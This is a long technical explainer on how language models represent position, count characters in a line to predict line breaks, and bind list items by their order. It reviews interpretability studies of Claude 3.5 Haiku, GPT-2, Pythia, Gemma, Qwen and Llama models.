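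Adding one word at the start of the text leaves the score unchanged but can change which direction is most important. Pairs that rotate slowly have this problem only over long distances. A simple fix is to count positions backward from the query, so that the query needs no rotation and each key is rotated by its offset from the query. This is equally exact, because shifting all positions by the same amount does not change any score.

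The choice may affect one of the main findings. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for prompts such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", which the model should complete with "Kelly". They used 15 wordings and two orders of the names. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by name order, while Pythia-160M's grouped mainly by wording. The comparison treats two circuits as different if they use different singular directions, and changing the wording usually moves the names to other positions. Some of Pythia's apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore come from the rotation. GPT-2 has no rotation, so this does not affect its result.

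The circuits are small enough to inspect. On these prompts, those in Gemma 2 2B averaged 87 components, compared with 688 for the earlier method. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted strong examples better than random ones. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The two rotary models would be expected to have lower rates if some directions changed meaning with position, but Gemma is also much larger, which could explain its lower rate.

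Some of the descriptions refer to order. When "Kelly" was the second name, four of GPT-2's heads marked it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and a later head attended to it because of that signal. ACC++ can trace this kind of positional information from the component that writes it to the one that reads it.

A previous-token head that relies on its biases, like those in Qwen2.5-7B, would be harder to trace. ACC++ adds the biases to the score as a constant and looks for causes among the outputs of earlier components. Removing every signal from such a head might leave its attention almost unchanged.

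Franco, Loughridge and Crovella's related study of singular vectors gives some support for using these directions as features. In Pythia-160M, they found that one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention to a token. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few of them, so this concentration does not simply reflect a few large singular values.

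The toy rotary model in that study put distance-sensitive features in faster-turning dimensions. If large models do the same, an analyst could check whether a direction $u_k$ is likely to be positional by computing $W_Q u_k$ and finding which rotating pairs contain most of its length. So far, only the toy model provides evidence for this placement.

### Choosing a tool

The table compares how the tools handle position.

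| Tool | Models | Rotation | Separate term for position | Evidence for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders | an 18-layer transformer | only through the finished attention patterns | no | lower error than when each feature uses a single head |
| Sparse post-training | GPT-2 | none in the model | no | 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs per graph edge |
| Lorsa and complete replacement models | Pythia-160M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | included, with newly learned queries and keys | none described | about 11% of output variance unexplained in one test |
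| HeadVis | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 1B | up to the user's server in the public version | none described | attention changes as expected when words are replaced |
| ACC++ | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | included, applied to the token vectors | no | removing the listed signals lowers the attention weight |

Most of this evidence concerns content or reconstruction accuracy. None of these tests checks whether the explanation predicts the new score when the same two features are moved to a different offset.

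The best first step for a previous-token head in a rotary model is to compute the positional kernel from the average query and key, which requires none of these tools. HeadVis can then help find texts where the head's attention doesn't match the kernel, such as those where it attends to the previous token only within a word. A multi-token transcoder can show what information the head carries and which other heads carry it too. Lorsa is less suitable because it divides the head by the words the head copies and may learn a different preference for offsets.

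Feature lists are more useful when a head matches position features, such as those at GPT-2's input or a paragraph feature in Gemma. HeadVis suits this case if a good dictionary is available, because it shows the position features by name and its scores come from the original model. ACC++ is better without a dictionary, or when the analyst wants to know which earlier component supplied the position signal. For Qwen3-1.7B, the complete replacement model gives a whole graph with little effort, but the analyst should first check that the Lorsa head and the original head attend to the same tokens, especially in texts where several tokens could match.

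## Counting characters in a line of text

Emails, source code, scanned articles and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. To predict where such a line ends, a language model needs the number of characters on the line so far, the number the line can hold, and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these numbers, because the model receives each token only as an entry in its vocabulary. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes them. Heads in the first layer turn distance in tokens into a character count, and heads in later layers compare that count with the width of earlier lines. Lists of feature pairs explain the later heads well, but not the heads in the first layer.

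One of their prompts has a limit of 50 characters per line, which Haiku has to infer from the earlier lines, each of which stopped because the next word would not have fitted. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding " aluminum", which is nine characters with its space, would bring the line to 51, so Haiku predicts a newline, the token that ends a line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is " tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so Haiku writes the word.

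For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### Turning tokens into characters

A token's embedding already reflects its length. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's embeddings over all tokens of the same length, from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lay roughly on a circle. To count the characters in a line, attention heads can add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline.

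In the 2026 version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues sketch a single head that could do this. It gives each token since the last newline a small, fixed share $\alpha$ of its attention, and the newline gets the rest. The newline adds nothing to the output. Every other token adds a vector in one fixed direction, with a length proportional to its number of characters. After tokens of lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, the head's output in that direction is

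$$\alpha\,(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n)$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a line of 42 characters gives an output of 2.1. The head can give an attention weight of $\alpha$ to at most $1/\alpha = 20$ tokens, so lines with more tokens would need more heads.

Several heads in Haiku's first layer (layer 0) use a rougher version of this method. Such a head attends only to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens. The line is still short if the head attends entirely to the newline, and longer than a certain number of tokens if the head ignores it. The head's OV circuit in effect multiplies that number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

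Head L0H1 attends to the newline for about four tokens, then to a window of about four to eight tokens. The table shows which counts its output supports.

| Where L0H1 attends | Effect on the character count |
|---|---|
| the last newline | supports 5–20, opposes 30–80 |
| recent tokens of average length | supports about 40 |
| recent tokens of under 4 characters | shifts toward 10–35 and away from counts above 40 |
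| recent tokens of 5 characters or more | shifts the opposite way |

When the head divides its attention between the newline and recent tokens, its output is a mixture of these effects.

L0H1 alone can't distinguish 60 characters from 100, because by then it has stopped attending to the newline. But the heads stop at different distances. Each head's output varies along a nearly straight line, and because these lines point in different directions, the sum of the outputs traces a curve as the text line grows. Five heads in layer 0, one of them a previous-token head, together predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. With 11 heads from the first two layers, $R^2$ rises to 0.97.

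The heads in layer 1 also read layer 0's estimate and refine it. Gurnee and colleagues left the per-token networks out of this analysis because the attention heads affect the count about four times as much.

The count is still imprecise after layer 1, where classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained on the residual stream had a typical error of five characters. It becomes more precise over the next two layers.

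### A curve in six dimensions

To see how Haiku stores the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual vectors at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions account for 95% of the variance among these averages. In the first three, the averages form a helix-like curve, as GPT-2's position embeddings do.

Ten of the 10 million features in their dictionary together cover this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, with wider ranges at higher counts. At the word "called" in the example, two are active, one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and one for roughly 45 to 65. Vectors rebuilt from the ten features alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's own direction. These features represent something the model has computed from the text, unlike the position features at GPT-2's input.

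A single direction would not be enough to represent the count, even though a linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The model would have to represent 150 different counts by the length of a vector, and normalisation removes most differences in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and point in different directions.

A simplified model shows what the extra dimensions contribute. In it, the count moves around a circle once every 150 characters. Adding a second and third circle, which the count moves around two and three times as fast, brings the total to six dimensions. The table gives the similarity between the vectors for two counts.

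| Difference between the counts | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 75 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

With three circles, a difference of five characters lowers the similarity by 0.10 instead of 0.02, so nearby counts are easier to tell apart. The disadvantage is that the similarity no longer falls steadily. It drops below zero, recovers at a difference of about 50, and drops again.

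Gurnee and colleagues found this rise and fall, which they call ringing, in Haiku's average vectors, in their classifiers and in the directions of the features. They also produced it in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. Ringing seems to result generally from fitting many distinguishable points into a few dimensions. A sum of circles also describes Haiku's curve fairly well, explaining at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

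Two experiments show that Haiku uses the curve. Removing the count dimensions from one early layer raised the prediction error substantially only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" prompt, Gurnee and colleagues edited the last two tokens' vectors in three early layers, subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku ended the line.

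### Comparing the count with the width

Each newline carries features for the width of the line it ends. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current line's character count so far. A boundary head attends strongly to an earlier newline when the current line is slightly shorter than the line that newline ended.

The mechanism is similar to the peak method of a previous-token head in GPT-2, with characters in place of tokens. Put a count of $i$ characters on a circle at the angle $\omega i$ and a width of $k$ characters at the angle $\omega k$. If the QK matrix turns the count forward by $\omega\varepsilon$, the score is

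$$A\cos(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon))$$

The score is highest when the line has $\varepsilon$ characters left. For a width of 50 and an $\varepsilon$ of 5, it peaks at a count of 45. If the count and the width each had only one direction, the score would be proportional to their product $ik$, so it would keep rising with the count and have no peak near the limit.

In Haiku's residual stream, the directions for count and width are only loosely related. Their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25 and is highest when the count equals the width. Multiplying the directions by a boundary head's query and key weights raises the maximum similarity to almost 1, and each count then best matches a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no such structure in a random head of the same layer. The curves also cause ringing, which adds weaker matches to the boundary head's scores, but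 the softmax suppresses them.

One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output can be the same at two different distances from the limit. In a set of three heads, one gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The second head's output changes most between 5 and 15 characters left, and the third's between 10 and 20. The sum of the three outputs separates all these distances and forms a curve that lies mostly in two dimensions. Haiku has several such sets in different layers.

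How Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines remains unknown. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it could use the width of the longest line or an average weighted towards recent lines.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, some features are active when the end of the line is near, whatever the next word is. Later features also depend on the next word. In the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature in the attribution graph is active when the next word would make the line too long. Its two largest inputs are a feature for the approaching end of the line and a feature for saying "aluminum". Other features instead suppress the newline when the next word just fits.

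Gurnee and colleagues found that, at about 90% of the model's depth, the average vectors for the number of characters remaining are nearly perpendicular to those for the length of the next token. This makes it simple to decide whether the next token fits, because a flat boundary can separate the two cases. If both sets of vectors lay along the same direction, eight characters left and ten needed would give the same sum as ten left and eight needed.

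On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a random place where the line ends above a random place where it doesn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku predicted a different next word. The analysis also uses the length of a single token, so it doesn't explain how Haiku handles long words made of several tokens.

Replacing the estimate of characters remaining at the last token also changed whether Haiku predicted a newline in the "aluminum" prompt. The experiments are therefore evidence that Haiku uses both the character count and the remaining space. The evidence for the final comparison is weaker because it rests mainly on the geometry of average vectors.

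### Moving the start of the line

The counting heads depend on finding where a line starts. Gurnee and colleagues looked for other text in which these heads are active and found that some of them, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attend instead to the characters "@@" in listings of changes to source code. There, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count.

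They then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the previous newline and the "@@", and Haiku's newline prediction broke down. The "@@" also disrupted Haiku's answers when they asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. Haiku seemed to judge the length of the line with "@@" by the text that followed it.

To test whether any odd pair of characters would have this effect, they inserted 180 different pairs at the same places. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, including ">>", "}}" and "||", had a large effect, and most of these were also related to code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline generally affected the prediction more.

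The experiment supports the claim that these heads measure from a marker identified by its content. But the correlation across pairs could also arise if characters from source code lead Haiku to predict code instead of prose, making it less likely to wrap the line. Inserting "@@" while holding the heads' attention at its original values would distinguish the two explanations.

### Distance in tokens and distance in characters

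Boundary heads and the counting heads in layer 0 both attend to newlines, but they use different kinds of position.

QK attribution revealed how a boundary head works because the head matches two features written by earlier layers. In an early example, the leading key-side feature was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long", and the leading query-side feature was "the current character count is 35–50". These two features explain the score almost completely, but their ranges overlap, so the labels do not show that the head scores highest when the line width is slightly larger than the count. An analyst has to compare the weights of several neighbouring pairs to see that.

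The interventions on the character count changed the prediction without moving any tokens. This suggests that boundary heads use the count and don't rely only on the number of tokens since the newline, which rises with it. If Haiku uses rotary encoding, token distance would also affect the weight of each feature pair, but the count would still matter.

Heads in layer 0 have no count from earlier heads to read, and every newline has the same embedding. If position didn't affect the attention scores, a counting head would divide its newline attention equally among all the newlines in the text. It couldn't pick out the last one, so the count would never restart. L0H1 attends to a newline for four tokens and then stops attending to it, so its scores must depend on distance in tokens.

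The feature pairs listed for L0H1 would depend on how the model encodes position, which Gurnee and colleagues do not specify. If Haiku adds position vectors at the input, the dictionary might contain features for them. If position acts only inside the attention score, the list would contain a "newline" feature on the key side at every distance and would not explain why the head stops attending after four tokens. Gurnee and colleagues show this behaviour by plotting each head's average attention to the last newline against the number of tokens since that newline, which gives a positional kernel for one kind of key.

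The layer-0 heads convert token distance into a character count. A feature list can show the count but may miss the distance. An analyst who starts from the boundary heads therefore gets a readable explanation of how Haiku uses the count, but would need kernels or a similar method to explain where the count comes from.

### Line breaks in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated parts of the study using open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and counted a prediction as correct if the model's top token contained a line break where the wrapped text had one. They also trained linear regression probes at each layer to predict the character count from the residual stream.

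| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variance of average vectors in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across four sizes | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
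| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% across the family | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |

Size alone does not explain the differences. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, reached only 19.7%, far below the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data matter more, especially how much formatted text they contain. But GPT-2 is also the only family tested that adds learned position vectors at the input, while the others use rotary encoding. We can't tell from these results whether the training data or the position encoding explains GPT-2's low accuracy.

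The accuracy figures also cover only the places where a line should end, so a model that predicted a newline too early in many lines could still score well.

The probes were most accurate at layers 3 to 18, depending on the model, whereas Haiku's count was already accurate after layer 1. Three dimensions held at least 93.9% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, where they held 78.8%. The next three dimensions usually looked less regular than in Haiku.

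Some of these differences may come from using a single line width. When every line can hold 150 characters, the number of characters remaining is always about 150 minus the character count, so a probe for one quantity can succeed by reading the other. Haiku computes the remaining space in later layers than the count. If the open models do the same, a probe that reads both would perform best at a later layer. The experiments on Haiku avoided this problem by mixing many line widths.

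Using a single line width also makes the results on geometry harder to interpret. T-Tech found that, in the plane of the first two dimensions, the average vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B make about one turn every 155 characters. This is close to the line width, so the period might change if the lines were shorter. The web version of the study also reports that the curve turns clockwise in some models and counterclockwise in others. This difference is meaningless because the sign of each axis is arbitrary, and reversing one axis reverses the direction of the turn.

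A high probe score doesn't guarantee accurate newline predictions. Pythia-160m has a much higher $R^2$ than Gemma-3-4B, but it predicts newlines far less accurately than any Gemma 3 model. A linear probe may also measure a count poorly if the model represents that count along a curve.

The evidence from sparse autoencoders agrees better with the original study. Sinii and Balagansky looked for features whose average activity varied most with the character count in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Many were active only over a limited range of counts. One in Llama peaks near 62 characters, and one in Gemma near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma, the directions of the selected features also contain nearly all of the curve. The match is less close in GPT-2.

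These results make it likely that many models represent the character count with a family of features along a curve. They don't show that the models use boundary heads, because Sinii and Balagansky did not examine individual heads or change the count inside a model.

### Brackets, indentation and tables

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether similar curves appear for other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The quantities were the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, rows and columns in tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers.

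They averaged the residual vectors for each value and counted the dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variance in these averages. To compute a twist score for each head, they multiplied the averages by the head's query weights, correlated the distances between the averages before and after the multiplication, and subtracted that correlation from one. A score of zero means the head preserves the relative distances.

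| Quantity | Best probe score | Dimensions | Highest twist in Gemma models | Highest twist in Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.53–0.57 | 1 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.13 |
| Table column | 0.98–1.00 | 1 | – | – |
| Table row | 0.75–0.82 | 1–4 | 0.14–0.22 | 0.24 |
| Indentation | 0.94–0.95 | 1–3 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.80 |
| Order of magnitude | 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0.21–0.29 | 0.72 |

The probe score is $R^2$ for the order of magnitude and accuracy for the rest.

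Bassi and Tomar conclude that a quantity forms a clean one-dimensional curve when the model can read it from the token itself, as they say it can for bracket depth and table columns. The shape has more dimensions when the model has to combine information from several tokens, as it does for table rows and indentation.

The results for brackets do not support this well. An opening bracket is the same token at depth 2 as at depth 7, so it indicates depth only to the extent that some brackets are more common at some depths. The probes reached more than 99% accuracy on their training data but only 53% to 57% on new data. In the plotted layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 is clearly different, so one direction can account for most of the variance among the averages by separating depth 0 from the rest. Haiku's character counts, by contrast,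 spread along the whole curve.

Table columns pose a similar problem, since the same symbol separates every column in a row. Haiku seems to count the columns. Gurnee and colleagues found features on these separators for particular rows and columns, and in larger tables the row and column counts showed the same ringing as the character count.

Indentation in Qwen3-4B gives the best evidence of something like a boundary head. The heads that twist it most keep the indentation levels in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77. The heads that twist the order of magnitude most rearrange its values, with a rank correlation of at most 0.23. But Haiku's boundary heads depend on a match between the count in the query and the width in the key. The twist score uses only the query weights, so a high score doesn't show that a head makes such a match.

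Qwen3-4B twists indentation more than the Gemma models do. Bassi and Tomar suggest that rotary encoding might explain this, but Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding too, so the difference must have another cause.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced the top three dimensions of each quantity with those of a token that had a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.43, while replacing three random dimensions had almost no effect. The information is therefore concentrated in a few dimensions. But the experiment measured only the probe, and they acknowledge that it does not show whether the model uses those dimensions when it writes text.

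### The complexity tax

Haiku's character count is a single number, but the dictionary represents it with ten features. The line width has its own family of features. If that family also has ten, describing one boundary head by feature pairs requires 100 weights, and describing three heads requires 300. If the count and the width are instead treated as curves, describing each head requires only the two curves and the offset between them.

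Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a complexity tax. An accurate feature description can still make the computation look more complicated than it is. They do not recommend starting with curves, though, because they tried that and it failed. Before looking at the features, they trained probes for the wrong quantities because they did not know that Haiku keeps the line width separate from the count, that it stores the width only on newlines, or that a single direction could not represent the count properly.

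An analyst who knows which features belong together can recover most of the simplicity by adding up their terms. Let $f_a(i)$ be the average activation of count feature $a$ at $i$ characters, $g_b(k)$ the average activation of width feature $b$ at $k$ characters, and $w_{ab}$ the weight that the head gives to the pair. The total is

$$S(i, k) = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, g_b(k)\, w_{ab}$$

A plot of this sum against the count and the width would show a ridge where the width exceeds the count by the amount the head responds to most strongly. In a rotary model, the weights also depend on the distance in tokens, so the analyst would need a separate plot for each distance of interest.

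Finding the feature families is the hard part. When Gurnee and colleagues looked through the texts that activated each feature, dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines. The differences between them became clear only on text the researchers had wrapped at known widths. Sinii and Balagansky also found that automatic descriptions of features in open models often missed their role in counting.

Families can also overlap. In Haiku, three features are active at about 20 to 45 characters. One responds at any line width, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly when the limit is near. Still, dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, so a larger dictionary didn't divide it much more finely. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the fixed starting point at zero keeps the division stable.

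Other variables may not divide as neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the curves and surfaces that represent concepts such as years, days of the week, colours and temperature in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder and added features one at a time to see how many each concept needed. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupies. The autoencoders spread each concept over many partly redundant features, a pattern Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. For years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

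They argue that this also explains why changing a single feature often has little or unpredictable effect. Strengthening one feature pushes the vector off the curve instead of along it. The successful interventions on Haiku's count avoided this problem by replacing the average vector for one count with the average for another.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several similarity measures for finding related features automatically. Grouping features by direction failed, because features for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Grouping them by which are active together and which exclude each other worked better. Their preferred method, an Ising model from statistical physics, treats each feature as on or off and estimates the direct link between every pair, after allowing for how often each is active. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias,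 as well as one for uncertainty in scientific measurements that the researchers had not been looking for.

Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable because some features respond to several things at once and blur the groups. They did not test it on character counts, which would be a useful case because the correct groups are known. Features for neighbouring counts should be active together, and features for distant counts should exclude each other.

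## Finding the right item in a list by its order

A model that reads "Ann has the ale, Bob has the beer, Cal has the cider" can answer "Who has the beer?" with "Bob". To do so, it has to track which person goes with which drink, a problem researchers call binding. A head that always attends a fixed number of tokens back can't solve this problem, because the distance to the answer changes with the wording.

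One explanation is that the model numbers the pairs. "Bob" and "beer" both belong to the second pair, so early layers write the same ordinal index, "second", into both vectors. When the question mentions "beer", a head attends to the earlier "beer" and copies its index. A later head attends to a name with the same index and copies "Bob" to the end of the question.

Because of the causal mask, the vector at "Bob" depends only on the text up to that point, so changing his drink from "beer" to "brandy" later in the text can't affect it. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that such a vector can still hold an address, which a later vector associates with the missing value. An ordinal index would work as an address, because Bob is already the second person before the text mentions his drink.

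### Telling order from distance

Adding filler words can distinguish an ordinal index from a token position or an offset, but only if the words are in the right place. The table shows the effect of adding four words, such as "and as it happens", to the example. Each word counts as one token, punctuation doesn't count, and the offset is the distance from the last word of the question.

| Filler | Token position of "Bob" | Offset to "Bob" | Place in the list |
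|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 11 | second |
| before "Ann" | 9 | 11 | second |
| before "Cal" | 5 | 15 | second |

Adding filler at the start changes the token positions but not the offsets. Adding filler before "Cal" increases the offset to "Bob" from 11 to 15, which was the offset to "Ann" in the original text. A head that attended to "Ann" based on distance would now attend to "Bob", while a head that matches ordinal indices would still attend to the right person.

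### A shared label for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add a label, called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. In their account, the vectors at the $k$-th person and the $k$-th attribute are

$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the person and the attribute, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the two forms of the label.

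They tested this on LLaMA-30B with texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Alice or Bob lived in. From 500 texts, they estimated the average difference between the second label and the first. They added this difference to the vector at the first country and subtracted it from the vector at the second. If the model uses the labels to match people with countries, it should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok.

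Accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the labels of the two people had the same effect. Exchanging the labels of both people and countries restored accuracy on the original pairs to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

An average difference can work only if the second pair gets nearly the same label in every text, whichever name and country it contains. But the names and countries were all single tokens, so the second pair was also at the same token position every time, and the label could have stood for that position rather than the pair's order in the list.

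Two more experiments make this less likely. Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotary positions of the two people's names until the names had traded places, and the answers hardly changed. The model therefore doesn't use the token positions of the names when it answers, although it could have used them earlier to compute the labels. The labels also worked across tasks. In a version with three pairs, where chance is 33%, the capitals task reached 88% accuracy with its own labels and 87% with labels from texts that listed all the people before any of the attributes. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and labels from a task with attributes several tokens long gave 47%.

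Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every large enough Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, though one question-answering task involved a different mechanism. Points between or beyond the original IDs often worked as IDs too. The model distinguished two pairs when their IDs were far apart but confused them when the IDs were close together. They suggested that attention heads compare the IDs, but did not look for such heads.

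### Steps along the order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for the list order in the model's internal vectors. Their prompts placed seven objects in seven boxes and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's name in that last sentence and computed their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the first component arranged the boxes by their place in the list. Dai and colleagues call the small set of directions that contains this order the ordering subspace.

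They then pushed the vector of the first box along this component in equal steps. In one list, the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. After one to six steps, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. It repeated the map and skipped the coat, probably because each place in the list covers a range of values, and a fixed step can stop short of the next range. Over 1,000 prompts, the probability of each object was generally highest after the expected number of steps.

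To separate order from token position, Dai and colleagues put filler of different lengths before the list. The main component was strongly correlated with the order of the boxes and almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler. This rules out absolute position as the explanation, but not relative position, because filler before the list doesn't change the offsets between tokens within it.

In a more informative test, Dai and colleagues repeated a fixed clause, such as "the PC is in Box Z", so that boxes with different places in the list had the same token position. The vectors still formed a clear order. The third clause could contain either the second or the third distinct box, so the index seems to depend on the order of distinct items, not clauses. They judged this result from plots, which makes it less precise than the correlations.

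The index also doesn't require a relationship between the box and the object. When the text said only that an apple and Box E were somewhere around, their order values were still strongly correlated. A model could therefore number items as it reads and use the numbers for binding only when a question requires it.

Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models. More recently, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reported a subspace for relational binding that keeps its overall structure when the text is shuffled or partly removed. Steering the model along this subspace still changes its answers.

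### From the index to the answer

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how models use these indices. The model reads a story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answers a question about what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 80 pairs of stories for each test.

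They describe a recurring mechanism called a lookback. The model copies one piece of information, such as an index, to two places. One copy, the address, is at an earlier token, next to the information the model will need (the payload). The other copy, the pointer, is at a later token. An attention head matches the pointer in its query with the address in a key, and its OV circuit copies the payload.

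The model answers a question using two lookbacks. The first uses the character and container indices to find the drink's index. The second uses that index to find the drink.

The clearest evidence comes from a test in which copying an index and copying a word would produce different answers. In the original story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the correct answer about Carla's cup is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first, the drinks are new, and the correct answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final token from the second story into the original. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", because the vector carried the index "first" and the model used it to look up the first drink in the original story. After layer 56, copying the vector produced "tea", because by then it already contained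 the answer.

A related experiment used stories with a sentence stating that one character can see the other's actions, which requires a third lookback. Copying the vectors of this sentence from another story affected the answer up to layer 23. Copying the vectors of the question and answer tokens affected it after layer 31. Between those layers, only copying both sets together affected the answer. This is what one would expect if a head has to match a pointer with an address, because changing only one of them would break the match.

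Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 405B. But the experiments used only two characters, so every item was either first or last in its list, and they couldn't test how well the indices work for items in the middle of a longer list.

### The middle of a long list

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. It compared three ways a model could find an answer. The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, so a question about Ann leads to the group that contains "Ann". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself, which the model has retrieved earlier.

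A model might need the reflexive mechanism to answer a question like "Who has the beer?" The vector at "Bob" can't contain "beer", so a head can't find "Bob" by looking for "beer" there. However, the vector at "beer" can contain a pointer to "Bob". The "beer" in the question retrieves this pointer, and the final token uses it to find "Bob".

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts. In one pair, the first text lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the final token from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word.

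| Mechanism | Information in the copied vector | Predicted answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | – | tea |

In a list of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the position it indicated, so the index still narrowed the options.

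In the middle of the list, a different mechanism takes over depending on the answer's position in its group. When the answer comes last, as in "What does Bob have?", the model relies mostly on the lexical mechanism. When it comes first, as in "Who has the beer?", the reflexive mechanism is more important.

The 20% figure comes from a conflict that the researchers created between the mechanisms. In ordinary text, all the mechanisms point to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the item that both pointed to.

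They summarised the results in a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups indicated by the three mechanisms, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The table compares versions of the formula with Gemma 2 2B's answers on one task. A similarity of 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical.

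| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle of its group | Answer last in its group |
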